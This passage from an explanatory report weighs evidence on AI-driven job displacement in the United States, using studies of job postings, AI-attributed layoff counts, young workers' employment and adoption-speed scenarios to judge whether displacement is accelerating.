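Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on job openings or layoffs, but their results don't rule out a fairly large one. For each ten-point increase in the share of workers predicted to use AI, job postings could have fallen by up to about 8%, and the share of workers who become unemployed each month could have risen by up to 0.37 percentage points. That monthly share is normally about 1.1%, so this would be an increase of a third. The postings data end in February 2025 and the layoffs data in late 2025, before the more capable agents of 2026.

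The results also depend on how exposure is measured. Hartley and colleagues found a statistically significant 11% fall in job postings when they used Anthropic's measure, which is based largely on actual AI use. They distrust this result because already struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for the firms' troubles.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US counted about 31.9 million white-collar jobs of all kinds in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers conclude that firms never hired the missing workers, which matches the payroll data. But the 1.5 million figure is based on the assumption that the old trend would have lasted. The observed fall is about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers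 warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of all American layoffs and dismissals. In October 2026 there were only about 1,200, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

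This count could be too high or too low. The Brookings review points out that chief executives would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit they hired too many people. But the count includes only layoffs that companies announced and explicitly attributed to AI, according to 中财网's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's findings. It therefore misses unannounced layoffs and jobs that employers never filled. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend. Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and few call-centre agents could move straight into them.

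The evidence makes mass displacement before mid-2026 very unlikely. It is consistent with AI having reduced hiring of young office workers, but the size of any such effect is unclear.

### Would these data warn of a faster change?

Low displacement today is weak evidence about displacement three years from now. If AI now displaces 0.25% of the workforce each year, the most that the payroll data on young workers would suggest, Levy Yeyati's adoption formula can produce either a slow or a fast transition.

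| Yearly displacement | 14.6-year transition | 4.4-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.25% of the workforce | 0.25% |
| In one year | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| In two years | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| In three years | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The slow and fast transitions look the same at first, but displacement grows by about a third in the first year of the slow one and almost triples in the fast one. The growth of displacement therefore distinguishes them better than its level does. In the ADP records, the shortfall in young people's employment reached 15% by July 2025 and 19% by June 2026. It widened by about 0.47 percentage points a month up to July 2025 and 0.36 points a month after that, so there was no sign of the acceleration that a fast transition would bring.

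That is mildly reassuring, but the past trend could break. Better AI might suddenly make whole jobs replaceable that earlier models could only assist with. A recession could also prompt firms to make layoffs they have been putting off. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. It also reports that Goldman expects the current lull in both hiring and layoffs to last another year. Goldman's estimate of one in 11 American workers is about 15 million people.

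Hiring would probably change first, because an employer can leave a job unfilled without paying severance or upsetting its staff. Job postings are a less reliable signal than hiring, since AI makes it easier to post jobs that firms don't intend to fill. Workers' fears aren't a reliable guide yet either. Hartley and colleagues found that the average worker put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%, even though layoffs in occupations exposed to AI hadn't clearly risen.

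The next sign of displacement would be a hiring gap among older workers. Stanford's dashboard already shows faint evidence of one up to age 34. If employers then began dismissing experienced staff faster in AI-exposed jobs than in other jobs, displacement would have moved beyond a hiring freeze.

To tell whether workers were being displaced faster than the economy could adjust, governments would also need to know how long people take to find new work. People who lose jobs exposed to AI already take about five weeks longer, and those aged 35 and over are affected most, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A weak economy also lengthens job searches, so the most useful comparison is between exposed and unexposed workers in the same region.

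Labor force participation would be a better signal than unemployment, especially among people aged 25 to 54, since few of them are students or retired. The government's survey of displaced workers gives more complete information, but it runs only every two years, so most of the job losses in a 2.2-year transition could happen between surveys.
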